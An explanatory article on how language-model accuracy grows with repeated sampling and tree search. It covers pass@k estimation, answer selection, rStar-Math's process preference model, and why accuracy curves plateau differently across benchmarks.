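# How Language Model Accuracy Grows with More Rollouts, and Why the Trend Differs across Benchmarks

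## Rollouts, pass rates and ways to choose an answer

A large language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It picks each token partly at random, so it can get a problem wrong on one attempt and right on the next. Developers take advantage of this by running a model many times on one problem and returning a single answer. This is a form of test-time compute, or inference scaling, which means spending more computation on answering without changing the model. Accuracy usually rises with the number of attempts, but how much it rises depends heavily on the benchmark, the fixed set of problems with known answers that researchers use to measure it. On some benchmarks the gains nearly stop after a few dozen attempts, while on others they continue into the thousands.

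A rollout, which some papers call a sample or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a problem. For a maths word problem, it is one written solution, including the final answer. For an agent that repairs software, it is much longer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a model tools for finding and editing files in a codebase, and counted the entire exchange between model and tools as one attempt. In tree search, which branches out from partial solutions, a rollout is one pass through the tree that ends in a full solution. A hundred rollouts can therefore take very different amounts of computation in different studies.

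### Why one prompt gives different answers

At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws the next token at random from them. Before that, it divides the scores by a number T, the temperature. Up to notation, this is the rule in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025), with z for the scores:

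Pr(next token = i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose there are only two tokens, with scores 2 and 1. The higher-scoring token has probability 0.88 at T = 0.5, 0.73 at T = 1 and 0.62 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, its probability approaches 1, and in the limit the program always picks it. A maths solution can run to hundreds of tokens, and one different token early on can change the rest of the solution.

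At zero temperature, repeated sampling should not help, because a problem's success rate is either 0 or 1. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured how success rates change above zero temperature for four models on coding, mathematics and theory-of-mind questions, typically with 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly all the curves had one of two shapes. Either success is certain at zero temperature and decays as the temperature rises, or it starts at zero, climbs to a single peak and then decays. Repeated sampling helps on questions whose curve starts at zero, since the model's default answer to them is wrong.

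In practice, identical prompts can produce different outputs even at T = 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to server load. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because of rounding, the total depends slightly on that order. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the effect is worst in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, so a tiny early difference can lead to a different argument. This is mostly a problem for people trying to reproduce a score. Studies of repeated attempts deliberately set the temperature above zero to get varied outputs.

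### From p to pass@k

The single-attempt success rate, p, is the chance that one attempt by a given model solves a given problem. If attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging this last probability over all the problems in a benchmark gives pass@k, also known as coverage, which is the expected share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves.

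Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made the metric standard for code. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python problems, each with unit tests (short programs that check whether the code behaves correctly). They print three of the problems, on which their 12-billion-parameter Codex model had p = 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula gives these chances of at least one success:

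| p | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |

Orly and colleagues define a problem's hardness as the number of attempts needed for a 1 − 1/e (about 63%) chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, that number is −1/ln(1 − p), which is close to 1/p when p is small. A problem with p = 0.005 needs about 200 attempts.

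Nobody knows p exactly, of course. Researchers make N attempts, count the c correct ones, and have to estimate pass@k from that. The tempting move is to put c/N into the formula in place of p, but Chen and colleagues show that the result is biased. It comes out too low on average: (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, so random error in the estimate of p inflates the average failure rate. Their estimator avoids the problem:

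pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts, chosen from the N made, that contain no correct attempt. Every possible group is a fair draw of k attempts, so averaging over all of them introduces no bias.

With N = 10 attempts, c = 2 of them correct, and k = 3, there are C(10, 3) = 120 possible groups of three, of which C(8, 3) = 56 contain only wrong attempts. The estimate is therefore 1 − 56/120 = 0.533, whereas the simple formula with p = 0.2 gives 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. With hundreds of attempts, the binomial coefficients become too large to compute safely, so the code calculates the fraction as a product, here 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 = 0.467, and subtracts it from 1.

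The estimator works only for k up to N (Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples to report k up to 100). It returns zero for any problem with no correct attempt among the N, even if some attempts were nearly correct. On very hard problems, an estimate can rest on one or two lucky successes.

The best sampling temperature also depends on k. For a 679-million-parameter Codex model, it was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100, because a larger set of attempts benefits more from variety. A curve drawn at one fixed temperature therefore understates the model's performance at some values of k. The loss seems modest. Orly and colleagues found that an ideal mix of temperatures beats any single fixed one by about 10% at some values of k, and that much of this advantage disappears when a single temperature is retuned for each k.

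### Selection accuracy, and a warning about "pass@1"

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. A user normally receives one answer, and selection accuracy is the share of problems for which that answer is correct. Selection accuracy can be much lower than coverage. Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on standalone functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample, and its coverage with 100 samples was 77.5%. When Chen and colleagues chose one of the 100 samples without running the tests, using the highest average log-probability per token under the model, they got 44.5%. This rule gained about 7 points over a single sample, out of the roughly 40 that perfect selection would have gained.

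High coverage can also come from guessing. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess is correct with probability p = 0.25, and ten independent guesses include the correct option 94% of the time.

The label "pass@1" can refer to different quantities. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a "pass@1" of 53.3% on the 2024 AIME, a hard exam for American high-school students, and 90.0% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. For each problem, the system generated 64 trajectories by tree search, and a second model chose which one to return. The paper also uses "pass@1" for the scores of the underlying 7-billion-parameter model with a single attempt, which are 26.7% and 78.4%. Using the label for the search results is defensible, since the system submits only one answer. But 53.3% is selection accuracy over 64 rollouts, while 26.7% is the average of p,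 and the same results table lists the 53.3% beside 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which used no search. Anyone comparing "pass@1" scores across papers therefore has to check how many attempts per problem each score is based on.

### Ways to use many attempts

Choosing an answer is easiest when a task has an exact checker, such as a proof checker for formal proofs. The system can keep trying until an answer passes, so selection accuracy equals coverage. Unit tests for programs are less exact. They sometimes pass wrong programs, and each additional attempt is another chance for this to happen. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that 30% of the passing programs inspected on HumanEval were wrong. On CodeContests, the paper's own benchmark, generating many more tests reduced the figure from 62% to 4%.

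Majority voting and best-of-N are two ways to choose an answer when no checker exists. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the most common final answer among the attempts. It needs no additional model, but its accuracy stops improving once more attempts no longer change the most common answer, even if that answer is wrong. Best-of-N returns the attempt that a scoring model rates highest. The scoring model is one kind of verifier, which is anything that judges whether an answer is right, including unit tests and proof checkers.

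OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports o1's accuracy on the 2024 AIME under several of these arrangements: 74% with a single sample, 83% with a vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function re-ranked 1,000 samples. An accuracy figure for o1 on AIME is therefore incomplete without the number of samples and the method used to choose an answer. These scores do not show whether voting or re-ranking is better, because re-ranking used far more samples.

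Tree search intervenes earlier, by scoring partial solutions and spending more of the budget on the branches that look promising. The usual version is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). A process reward model, which scores each step of a solution as well as the end, often guides the search.

The remaining option is to make one attempt longer. OpenAI reports that o1's accuracy rises steadily with the time it spends on its chain of thought, in which it can detect a mistake and try another approach. This is called serial scaling because tokens are generated one after another, and each can build on all the earlier ones. Running separate attempts is called parallel scaling. The attempts can all run at once, so 64 of them can take only as long as the slowest one, but no attempt can use what the others found. Tree search combines serial and parallel scaling.

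### Early work, 2021–2022

Researchers used extra compute at test time before reasoning models existed, and they first carefully measured how it trades off against training compute in a board game. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained agents to play Hex, then varied the size of their search tree at play time from 1 to 512 positions. Playing strength rose along an S-curve, and ten times more training compute could replace about fifteen times more test-time compute. Later that year, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and trained a verifier to pick the best of 100 solutions. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times bigger, though accuracy began to fall once the verifier had more than about 400 solutions to choose from. In 2022, AlphaCode generated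 up to a million programs for each competitive-programming problem, of which it could submit ten, and its performance was still improving at a million.

### Why the axis is logarithmic

AlphaCode's results also show why researchers almost always plot these curves against the logarithm of the number of attempts. The best system in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* solved 21.0% of validation problems with a thousand samples per problem, 26.2% with ten thousand, 31.8% with a hundred thousand and 34.2% with a million. On an ordinary axis, the first three points would be crowded against the left edge. On a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width, those three lie close to a straight line and the last falls a little below it.

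A straight line on such a chart means that accuracy ≈ a + b · log₂(k), so every doubling of k adds b points. This is what "log-linear" means in most work on repeated sampling, although strictly the term describes charts with a logarithmic vertical axis. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) proposes "log-x chart" to avoid the confusion. For AlphaCode, b was about 1.6 points between a thousand and a hundred thousand samples, and about 0.7 over the final tenfold increase in samples.

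Going from one attempt to two takes one more attempt, while going from 1,024 to 2,048 takes another 1,024 for the same gain of b points. AlphaCode's step from 26.2% to 31.8% required 90,000 extra samples per problem, and the next, smaller step required 900,000. The same arithmetic applies to serial compute. The philosopher Toby Ord plots a reasoning model's accuracy on the hardest MATH problems against the logarithm of the number of tokens it writes and finds a straight line, so steady gains on these problems require exponential growth in tokens.

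Forethought argues that charts with a logarithmic compute axis make systems look better than they are. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the high-compute version of OpenAI's o3 scored well above o1, but it cost about $3,000 per task and used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the lowest-compute o1 setting. The logarithmic axis made that increase look modest. This criticism is fair at the high-compute end of a curve. At the low end, the same logarithmic trend gives gains for little extra compute, since three doublings take a system only from one attempt to eight.

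A log-linear trend must eventually flatten, because accuracy cannot pass 100%. Accuracy on a single problem follows an S-curve on a logarithmic axis. In the bottom row of the table above, it stays near zero for the first ten attempts, climbs steeply around 1/p attempts, and then levels off. A benchmark averages many such curves with different values of p, and the average can look straight over a long stretch. The plateau is the flat part, where more compute adds little or no accuracy within the range tested. Seeing a plateau depends partly on the axis, because a log-linear curve also appears to level off on a linear scale, even though each doubling still adds as much accuracy as the one before.

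## Tree search in rStar-Math: four benchmarks, two trends

In January 2025, Guan and colleagues reported that extra search keeps improving accuracy for longer on some mathematics benchmarks than on others. They ran rStar-Math with up to 64 trajectories per problem. By 64, accuracy had levelled off or was rising only slowly on MATH, the 2024 AIME and Olympiad Bench, but it was still rising steadily on College Math. The models and search procedure were the same on all four, so the difference must come from the problems, how well the models handle them, or chance.

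### How the search works

Monte Carlo tree search became well known through programs that play board games, such as AlphaGo. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) applied it to language models in a system called RAP, described in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*. In a game tree, each node is a position and each branch is a legal move. When RAP solves a maths word problem, its nodes hold the quantities the model has worked out so far, and its branches are sub-questions that the model poses and then answers.

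The algorithm repeats a cycle of four phases until its budget runs out:

1. Selection: starting from the problem, the algorithm moves down the tree, picking one child at each level, until it reaches a node with no children.
2. Expansion: the model writes several possible next steps, which become the new children.
3. Simulation: the model continues from one of them to a final answer.
4. Back-propagation: the algorithm passes a score back up the path and updates the record of every step on it.

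The records from earlier cycles guide the selection phase in later ones.

rStar-Math divides the work between two models, each with 7 billion parameters in the main version. A policy model writes the steps, and a process preference model, or PPM, scores them. The policy model writes each candidate step as a few lines of Python, with the reasoning in a comment. The system joins these lines to the code from all the earlier steps, runs the whole program, and throws away any candidate that fails to run. This catches undefined variables and malformed equations, but a step that adds two numbers it should have multiplied runs perfectly well. Only the PPM can catch that.

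To decide which candidate to follow, both RAP and rStar-Math use a rule called UCT, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees. In rStar-Math's version, the search picks the candidate step s with the highest value of

UCT(s) = Q(s) + c · √( ln N_parent(s) / N(s) ), where Q(s) = q(s) / N(s)

N(s) is the number of times the search has visited step s, and N_parent(s) is the number of times it has visited the step before s. q(s) is the total score s has received, so Q(s) is its average score per visit. The square-root term is a bonus for steps with few visits, and the constant c scales that bonus.

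Suppose the search has passed through the parent step ten times. It continued to step A eight times, with an average score of 0.6, and to step B twice, with an average of 0.4. With c = 2, the value Guan and colleagues used when generating training data, A gets 0.6 + 1.07 = 1.67 and B gets 0.4 + 2.15 = 2.55. The search tries B next, despite its lower average. If c were below about 0.37, it would choose A instead.

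Back-propagation works differently in training and in testing. During training, when the correct answers are known, a pass that ends in a correct answer adds 1 to the q of every step on its path, and a pass that ends in a wrong one subtracts 1. A step that lay on three correct paths and one wrong path therefore has q = 2 and an average of 0.5. From the third round of training, the PPM also gives each new step a starting score, which helps guide the search before any pass has gone through that step.

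At test time there is no answer key, so the search relies on the PPM. The policy model writes 32 candidates for each step, the PPM scores them, and four rollouts per step refine the scores. The system repeats the search until it has the required number of trajectories, then returns the one the PPM rates highest. One trajectory uses many more tokens than one plain attempt. On AIME it takes about 15,700 tokens on average, so 64 trajectories take about a million tokens per problem. On College Math the average is about 4,500, or about 290,000 tokens for 64.

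### Training the scoring model on pairs

A process reward model needs training data on the quality of individual steps, and such data is hard to get. The averages from tree search are one source. Guan and colleagues argue that these averages separate good steps from bad ones reliably, but are too noisy to rank one good step above another. They therefore train the PPM on comparisons. For each step they take the two candidates with the highest averages, provided that these lead to a correct final answer, and the two with the lowest, provided that these lead to a wrong one. Except at the final step, all four continue from the same earlier steps. This gives four pairs of a good and a bad step, and for each pair the training minimises

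loss = −ln σ( r(good) − r(bad) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r is the PPM's score, which lies between −1 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when the PPM gives both steps the same score, and falls to 0.13 when the good step scores 1 and the bad step scores −1. The formula does not include a target score for either step.

With the same policy model, the PPM modestly outperformed a scoring model trained directly on the averages, by 1.2 points on MATH, 3.3 on AIME (one problem), 2.4 on Olympiad Bench and 1.4 on College Math.

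The researchers built both models over four rounds, using 747,000 problems with known answers. In the first round, they used a 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to search for solutions and trained the 7B policy model on the best ones. In later rounds, they used the 7B models for the search and trained the next pair of models on each round's solutions.

### Gains up to 64 trajectories

The table gives results for the 7B model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The last column is the share of the accuracy gain from one attempt to 64 trajectories that the model had already achieved at the middle budget.

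| Benchmark | 1 attempt | 8 trajectories (16 on AIME) | 64 trajectories | Share of gain by the middle budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 78.4% | 89.4% | 90.0% | 95% |
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 88% |
| Olympiad Bench | 47.1% | 65.3% | 65.6% | 98% |
| College Math | 52.5% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 81% |

College Math made a larger share of its gain after eight trajectories than any other benchmark did, but its improvement also slowed. Its accuracy rose by about 2.2 points per doubling up to eight trajectories and by 0.5 points per doubling after that. On Olympiad Bench, the same figures are 6.1 and 0.1. On every benchmark, the early rates somewhat overstate the effect of adding trajectories, because the single attempt comes from the policy model alone and the jump to eight trajectories also includes the benefit of adding the tree and the PPM.

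Some of these differences come from very few problems. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the whole gain from 16 to 64 trajectories comes from solving one more problem. The version of MATH that Guan and colleagues used has 500 problems, so the last 0.6 points gained on it come from three problems.

The contrast also depends on the measure of progress. Between the middle budget and 64 trajectories, rStar-Math eliminated about 6% of its remaining errors on MATH, 7% on AIME, 1% on Olympiad Bench and 4% on College Math. By that measure, Olympiad Bench is the exception and College Math is not unusual.

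Guan and colleagues also trained three other policy models and ran them with the same PPM, which gives a rough test of whether the pattern repeats. These are the gains, in percentage points, from 8 trajectories (16 on AIME) to 64:

| Base model | MATH | AIME 2024 | Olympiad Bench | College Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.6 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 0.4 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
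| Phi3-mini (3.8B) | 1.0 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

Excluding AIME, where a single problem decides the figure, College Math gains clearly more than the other two benchmarks with both 7B models. With Phi3-mini the three gain about equally, and with the 1.5B model College Math gains least. If a fixed property of College Math, such as its subject matter, caused its larger gain, that gain should have appeared with all four models. So the two trends depend on the model as well as the benchmark, and they may not be robust.

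### Possible explanations

Guan and colleagues describe the two trends in their paper but don't explain them. In reply to a question on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and discuss papers, they wrote that they stopped at 64 trajectories because search takes a lot of compute. They expected that training on more olympiad-level problems would improve both models and raise the AIME score further. Their prediction implies that the AIME plateau comes from the models rather than the exam, but they left testing it to future work.

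Lack of room for improvement could easily explain the plateau on MATH, where accuracy was only 10 points below 100% at 64 trajectories. It cannot explain the plateaus on Olympiad Bench and AIME, where 34 and 47 points remained. College Math, which did not plateau, had 40 points remaining, not much more than Olympiad Bench.

For AIME, the paper offers a partial reason. Of the 14 problems that rStar-Math failed to solve, eight were geometry problems that Guan and colleagues describe as requiring visual understanding, which the system lacks. At least some of the eight must be solvable from text alone, however. A model that could solve none of them would score at most 22 out of 30, or 73%, and *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) reports 79.8% for DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model. rStar-Math also solves a geometry problem in the paper's appendix whose diagram is given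 as drawing code. Even if the limit were 73%, the system would have stopped improving six problems below it.

Wrong answer keys could also make a curve level off early, because search will produce an answer that matches a wrong key only by accident. After the fourth round, about 10% of the training problems remained unsolved. Guan and colleagues checked 20 of these by hand and found that 19 had wrong answers in the key. But many of the unsolved problems were synthetic problems that GPT-4 had written to enlarge the training set, and its solutions were sometimes wrong. The benchmark problems were not made this way, so the 19-out-of-20 rate can't be applied to them.

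Judging by the scores, College Math is the most likely of the four benchmarks to have a hidden ceiling. *MathScale* (2024) reported that GPT-4 scored 24.4% on it, against 51.8% on MATH. In Guan and colleagues' comparison, four much stronger and quite different systems score within five points of each other: 55.8% for Alibaba's QwQ, 57.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini, 58.9% for DeepSeek-V3 and 60.5% for rStar-Math. On AIME, the same four range from 39% to 57%. Wrong or oddly formatted answers in the College Math key would produce this bunching, but so would a large group of problems that are hard for all four systems. Either way, a ceiling should make the College Math curve flatten sooner than the others, which is the opposite of the reported trend.

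Overlap between training and test problems might make accuracy level off early, since a model needs little search to solve a problem it has already seen. In the same online discussion, Guan and colleagues said they had found and removed a few hundred suspect training examples for MATH, Olympiad Bench and another benchmark. They found no significant overlap for AIME or College Math. MATH and Olympiad Bench are also the two benchmarks where the last eightfold increase in trajectories added least, which may suggest a connection, but there is no evidence that any overlap remained after the removal.

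There is much better evidence that the scoring model limits accuracy. Guan and colleagues kept the policy model from the first round and tested it with the PPM from each round. Between the first PPM and the last, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 87.0% on MATH, from 10.0% to 43.3% on AIME, from 35.7% to 61.5% on Olympiad Bench and from 45.4% to 56.8% on College Math. Switching to the final policy model then added only 2 to 7 points. Results from the four base models also suggest that the PPM limits accuracy. Their single-attempt scores on MATH range over 10 points, but with the same PPM and 64 trajectories they finish within 4 points of each other.

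This explains why accuracy ends up where it does, but it applies to College Math as much as to the other three benchmarks. It would also explain the two trends if the PPM were less reliable on competition problems than on university ones, and there is some reason to think it is. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) found that a different process reward model's scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with final-answer correctness near the end of a solution, and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Search on AIME takes more than three times as many tokens per trajectory as on College Math, which suggests longer solutions and so more early steps with unreliable scores.

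Other results from the same study count against this explanation. The scores were also less reliable on problems unlike those in the reward model's training data, and Cinquin and colleagues think both weaknesses together explain why tree search didn't beat best-of-N in their tests. rStar-Math's training set leans heavily towards competition problems, so College Math is probably less familiar. MATH also fits the explanation poorly, because a trajectory there takes only about a fifth more tokens than on College Math.

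More recently, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) blamed the search rule. In *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, they point out that UCT keeps a separate visit count for each piece of text. In one of their examples, two branches solve a problem by the same substitution in different words, and a third uses a different method. The search has already explored one wording of the substitution eight times, but UCT gives the other wording as large a novelty bonus as the third branch, which it has barely tried. They prove, in a simplified one-step model, that if every inferior option comes in m equivalent wordings, the long-run loss from exploration is m times what it would be if those wordings shared a count.

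Their remedy estimates how familiar a branch is from the model's internal activations, so that rewordings of the same step share a count. Using it at test time instead of ordinary counts raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 3.8 points for one model and 2.7 for another, though both models had trained with the new method. rStar-Math uses ordinary counts and generates 32 candidates per step, so it probably wastes some effort on rewordings. Whether it wastes more on Olympiad Bench than on College Math is unknown.

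None of these explanations fits all four benchmarks. A direct test would compare coverage with selection accuracy at each budget. If coverage on Olympiad Bench kept rising between 8 and 64 trajectories while accuracy stayed flat, the PPM would be failing to select correct solutions that the search had found. If coverage also stayed flat, the search would be running out of new solutions. Guan and colleagues measured coverage under search, but they used it to compare their policy models, which had similar coverage by 64 trajectories. The trends may also differ because some benchmarks have more problems that a little more search would solve. The spread of problem difficulty alone can change the shape of an accuracy curve.

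### Search and selection in the earlier rStar

*Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced rStar, an earlier system from an overlapping team that separates search from selection more clearly. It applies tree search to small models without further training. In RAP, the model can only pose and answer the next sub-question, while in rStar the model can also write a single reasoning step, write all remaining steps at once, answer a sub-question again, or rephrase the problem. On 200 GSM8K problems, these extra options raised accuracy from 70.5% to 75.0%.

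After 32 rollouts, a second model checks each solution. It receives the first 20% to 80% of the steps and completes the rest. If it reaches the same final answer, the solution passes. The system then returns the passing solution with the highest score from the search.

On GSM8K, rStar improved accuracy markedly with only two rollouts, and both rStar and self-consistency kept gaining with more rollouts. RAP soon levelled off, and its accuracy with LLaMA3-8B-Instruct fell after four rollouts. Qi and colleagues attribute this partly to RAP's use of a single type of step, which limits the variety of solutions it can find.

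RAP's scores are probably another reason. The model that writes the solution also produces the scores, partly by judging whether each sub-question is useful. These judgements added little accuracy. When Qi and colleagues replaced them with random numbers, RAP's accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 24.3% to 22.9% with LLaMA2-7B, and from 56.3% to 55.5% with Mistral-7B. Adding self-evaluation to rStar lowered its accuracy with LLaMA3-8B from 74.4% to 70.3% under majority voting.

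RAP did better with a larger model or a more reliable score to guide the search. In the original paper, Hao and colleagues tested it on GSM8K with the larger LLaMA-33B. It solved 40.0% of problems with one iteration and 48.6% with ten, compared with 46.8% for a vote among ten ordinary samples. They also tested it on Blocksworld, a planning task in which the model must rearrange stacked blocks, and where part of the score is the number of required conditions the blocks meet. Doubling the iterations from 10 to 20 left success at 100% on two-step problems, but raised it from 86% to 88% on four-step problems and from 26% to 42% on six-step problems. This is the same split as in rStar-Math, but within a single benchmark. It arose because success on the shorter problems had little room to rise, while on the long ones the search had a fairly trustworthy score to follow. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*,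 a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), likewise concludes that tree search helps most where a system can check final answers reliably.

The importance of selection is clearest with LLaMA2-7B, the weakest model on GSM8K in Qi and colleagues' tests. A single attempt solved 12.5% of the problems. Voting over 64 samples solved 20.8%, and voting over the solutions from rStar's tree search solved 27.2%. When the second model's check replaced the vote, accuracy rose to 63.9%. rStar returns only answers that LLaMA2-7B has reached, so the tree must have contained a correct answer for at least 63.9% of the problems, and voting selected it for fewer than half of those.

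That jump needs a large caveat because the checking model, Phi3-mini, was far stronger on this benchmark than LLaMA2-7B, the model it checked. Qi and colleagues describe the two as similar in capability, but Phi3-mini solves 83.5% of GSM8K in a single attempt, so asking it directly would have produced more correct answers. The experiment is good evidence that the tree contained the correct answers, but it does little to show that a small model can find them without help.

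With LLaMA3-8B, Qi and colleagues varied the source of the candidate solutions and the way of choosing among them separately. These are the GSM8K results:

| Source of candidates | Majority vote | Check by Phi3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| RAP's tree search | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| 128 separate samples | 67.6% | 85.1% |
| rStar's tree search | 74.4% | 85.5% |

Under majority voting, rStar's search beats separate sampling by nearly 7 points, but with the check, its advantage shrinks to about half a point. The tree seems to have helped mainly by making correct answers more common among the candidates, which improves the results of a vote much more than those of a good checker. The search also used many tokens, averaging 367,000 per question for 32 rollouts with LLaMA2-7B. That is enough for 128 separate samples of almost 2,900 tokens each, far longer than a typical GSM8K solution of a few sentences.

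The check can help only if the search finds a correct answer. Checking with Phi3-mini added less than a point to RAP's accuracy, presumably because RAP's tree seldom contained a correct answer that the vote had missed. The relative gains from search and checking also change as the model improves. With LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, replacing 128 separate samples with rStar's search raised accuracy under voting by 4.0 points, and the check then added another 2.4.

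The benefit of the check depended on which model did it. When LLaMA3-8B-Instruct checked its own solutions, accuracy barely rose, from 88.70% to 88.78%. With GPT-4 as the checker, it reached 92.57%.

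## Repeated sampling on five benchmarks: the Large Language Monkeys study

The two rStar systems never go beyond 64 trajectories, and their scores depend heavily on how well a second model picks the answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues instead drew up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem, without tree search, and mostly measured coverage. Newer models have long outperformed the ones they used, so the shapes of the curves now matter more than the scores.

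| Benchmark | Task | Problems | An attempt succeeds if | Attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 128 | its final answer matches the key | 10,000 |
| MATH | Competition problems | 128 | its final answer matches the key | 10,000 |
| MiniF2F-MATH | MATH problems restated in Lean, a language for formal proofs | 130 | the Lean checker accepts the proof | 10,000 |
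| CodeContests | Competitive programming | 140 | the program passes every test | 10,000 |
| SWE-bench Lite | Reported faults in real software projects | 300 | the edited code passes the project's tests | 250 |

Every attempt at a problem used the same prompt, so attempts differed only through random sampling. The temperature was 0.5 or 0.6, except on SWE-bench Lite, where it was 1.6 because that worked best in a trial on 50 problems.

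### Coverage from one attempt to 10,000

On SWE-bench Lite, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, an average gain of about five points per doubling. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. That comparison favours repeated sampling because the 56% is coverage, which relies on the benchmark's own tests to pick out a successful edit from the 250. A developer with a newly reported bug often has no such tests.

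Some of the weakest models made the largest relative gains. Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, went from 0.02% on CodeContests with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. But all eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, solved no CodeContests problems. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia training data contained too little code. The models' p on these problems could still be above zero, but if p were above 0.03% on a problem, 10,000 attempts would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time.

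Because the team released its data, others can work out coverage at intermediate budgets. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, reanalysed four combinations of model and benchmark. Their failure rates give these coverage figures for the instruction-tuned Llama-3 models, which come from Meta:

| Model and benchmark | 16 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts | Never solved |
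|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 66.9% | 93.3% | 98.4% | 2 of 128 |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 80.7% | 96.9% | 98.4% | 2 of 128 |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 99.2% | 99.8% | 100% | 0 of 127 |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 15.8% | 28.7% | 37.9% | 87 of 140 |

The 70B model's results show how much the trend depends on the benchmark. On MATH, it gained 2.7 points per doubling of attempts between 16 and 1,000, but only 0.5 between 1,000 and 10,000, because it had almost no problems left to solve. On GSM8K, it had almost none left by 16 attempts. On CodeContests, its gain per doubling rose from 2.2 points in the first range to 2.8 in the second, with no sign of a plateau.

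### The fitted curve

Brown and colleagues found that a formula with two parameters describes most of their curves well. They call it an exponentiated power law:

coverage ≈ exp(a · k^(−b)), with a negative and b positive

At k = 1 the formula reduces to e^a, so a sets the coverage of a single attempt, while b sets how quickly coverage rises with k. Each doubling of k multiplies −ln(coverage) by 2^(−b). When coverage is high, −ln(coverage) is almost equal to the share of problems still unsolved, so each doubling reduces that share by a roughly constant fraction.

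Two data points are enough to determine both parameters. For the 8B model on MATH, the figures at 16 and 1,000 attempts give a ≈ −1.30 and b ≈ 0.42, so each doubling of attempts removes about a quarter of the remaining failures. The formula predicts 83.1% at 100 attempts and 97.4% at 10,000, compared with measured values of 82.9% and 98.4%. The gap at 10,000 attempts is little more than one problem.

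For the 70B model on CodeContests, the same calculation gives b ≈ 0.09, so coverage grows far more slowly. According to the formula, reaching 90% coverage takes fewer than 400 attempts in the MATH case and more than 100 trillion on CodeContests.

The formula gives an S-curve when the number of samples is plotted on a logarithmic axis. The curve is steepest at 37% coverage and nearly straight around that point, which is why many of the measured curves look log-linear. The steepest slope is about 11 percentage points per doubling of the number of samples when b = 0.42, and about 2.4 when b = 0.09. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the power law to how single-attempt success rates vary among problems, which the next section covers.

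The fit is worst on MiniF2F, especially for the 8B model, and the paper doesn't explain why. The formula always approaches 100% as the number of samples grows, so it cannot represent a benchmark with unsolvable problems. It also never gives exactly zero, which is Pythia's score on CodeContests.

A curve that fits the data well can still predict poorly beyond it. Singh and Singh asked how well coverage at 1,000 attempts per problem can be predicted from results at 16, if the supply of similar problems were unlimited. For the 8B model on MATH, the results at 16 attempts are consistent with any failure rate at 1,000 between 0.09% and 16.8%. The actual rate was 6.7%.

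The range is so wide because 16 attempts can barely distinguish a problem with p = 0.002 from an impossible one. The p = 0.002 problem fails all 16 attempts 97% of the time, yet 1,000 attempts solve it 86% of the time. Adding more problems doesn't fix this, but making 64 attempts on each problem narrows the range to between 6.6% and 6.8%.

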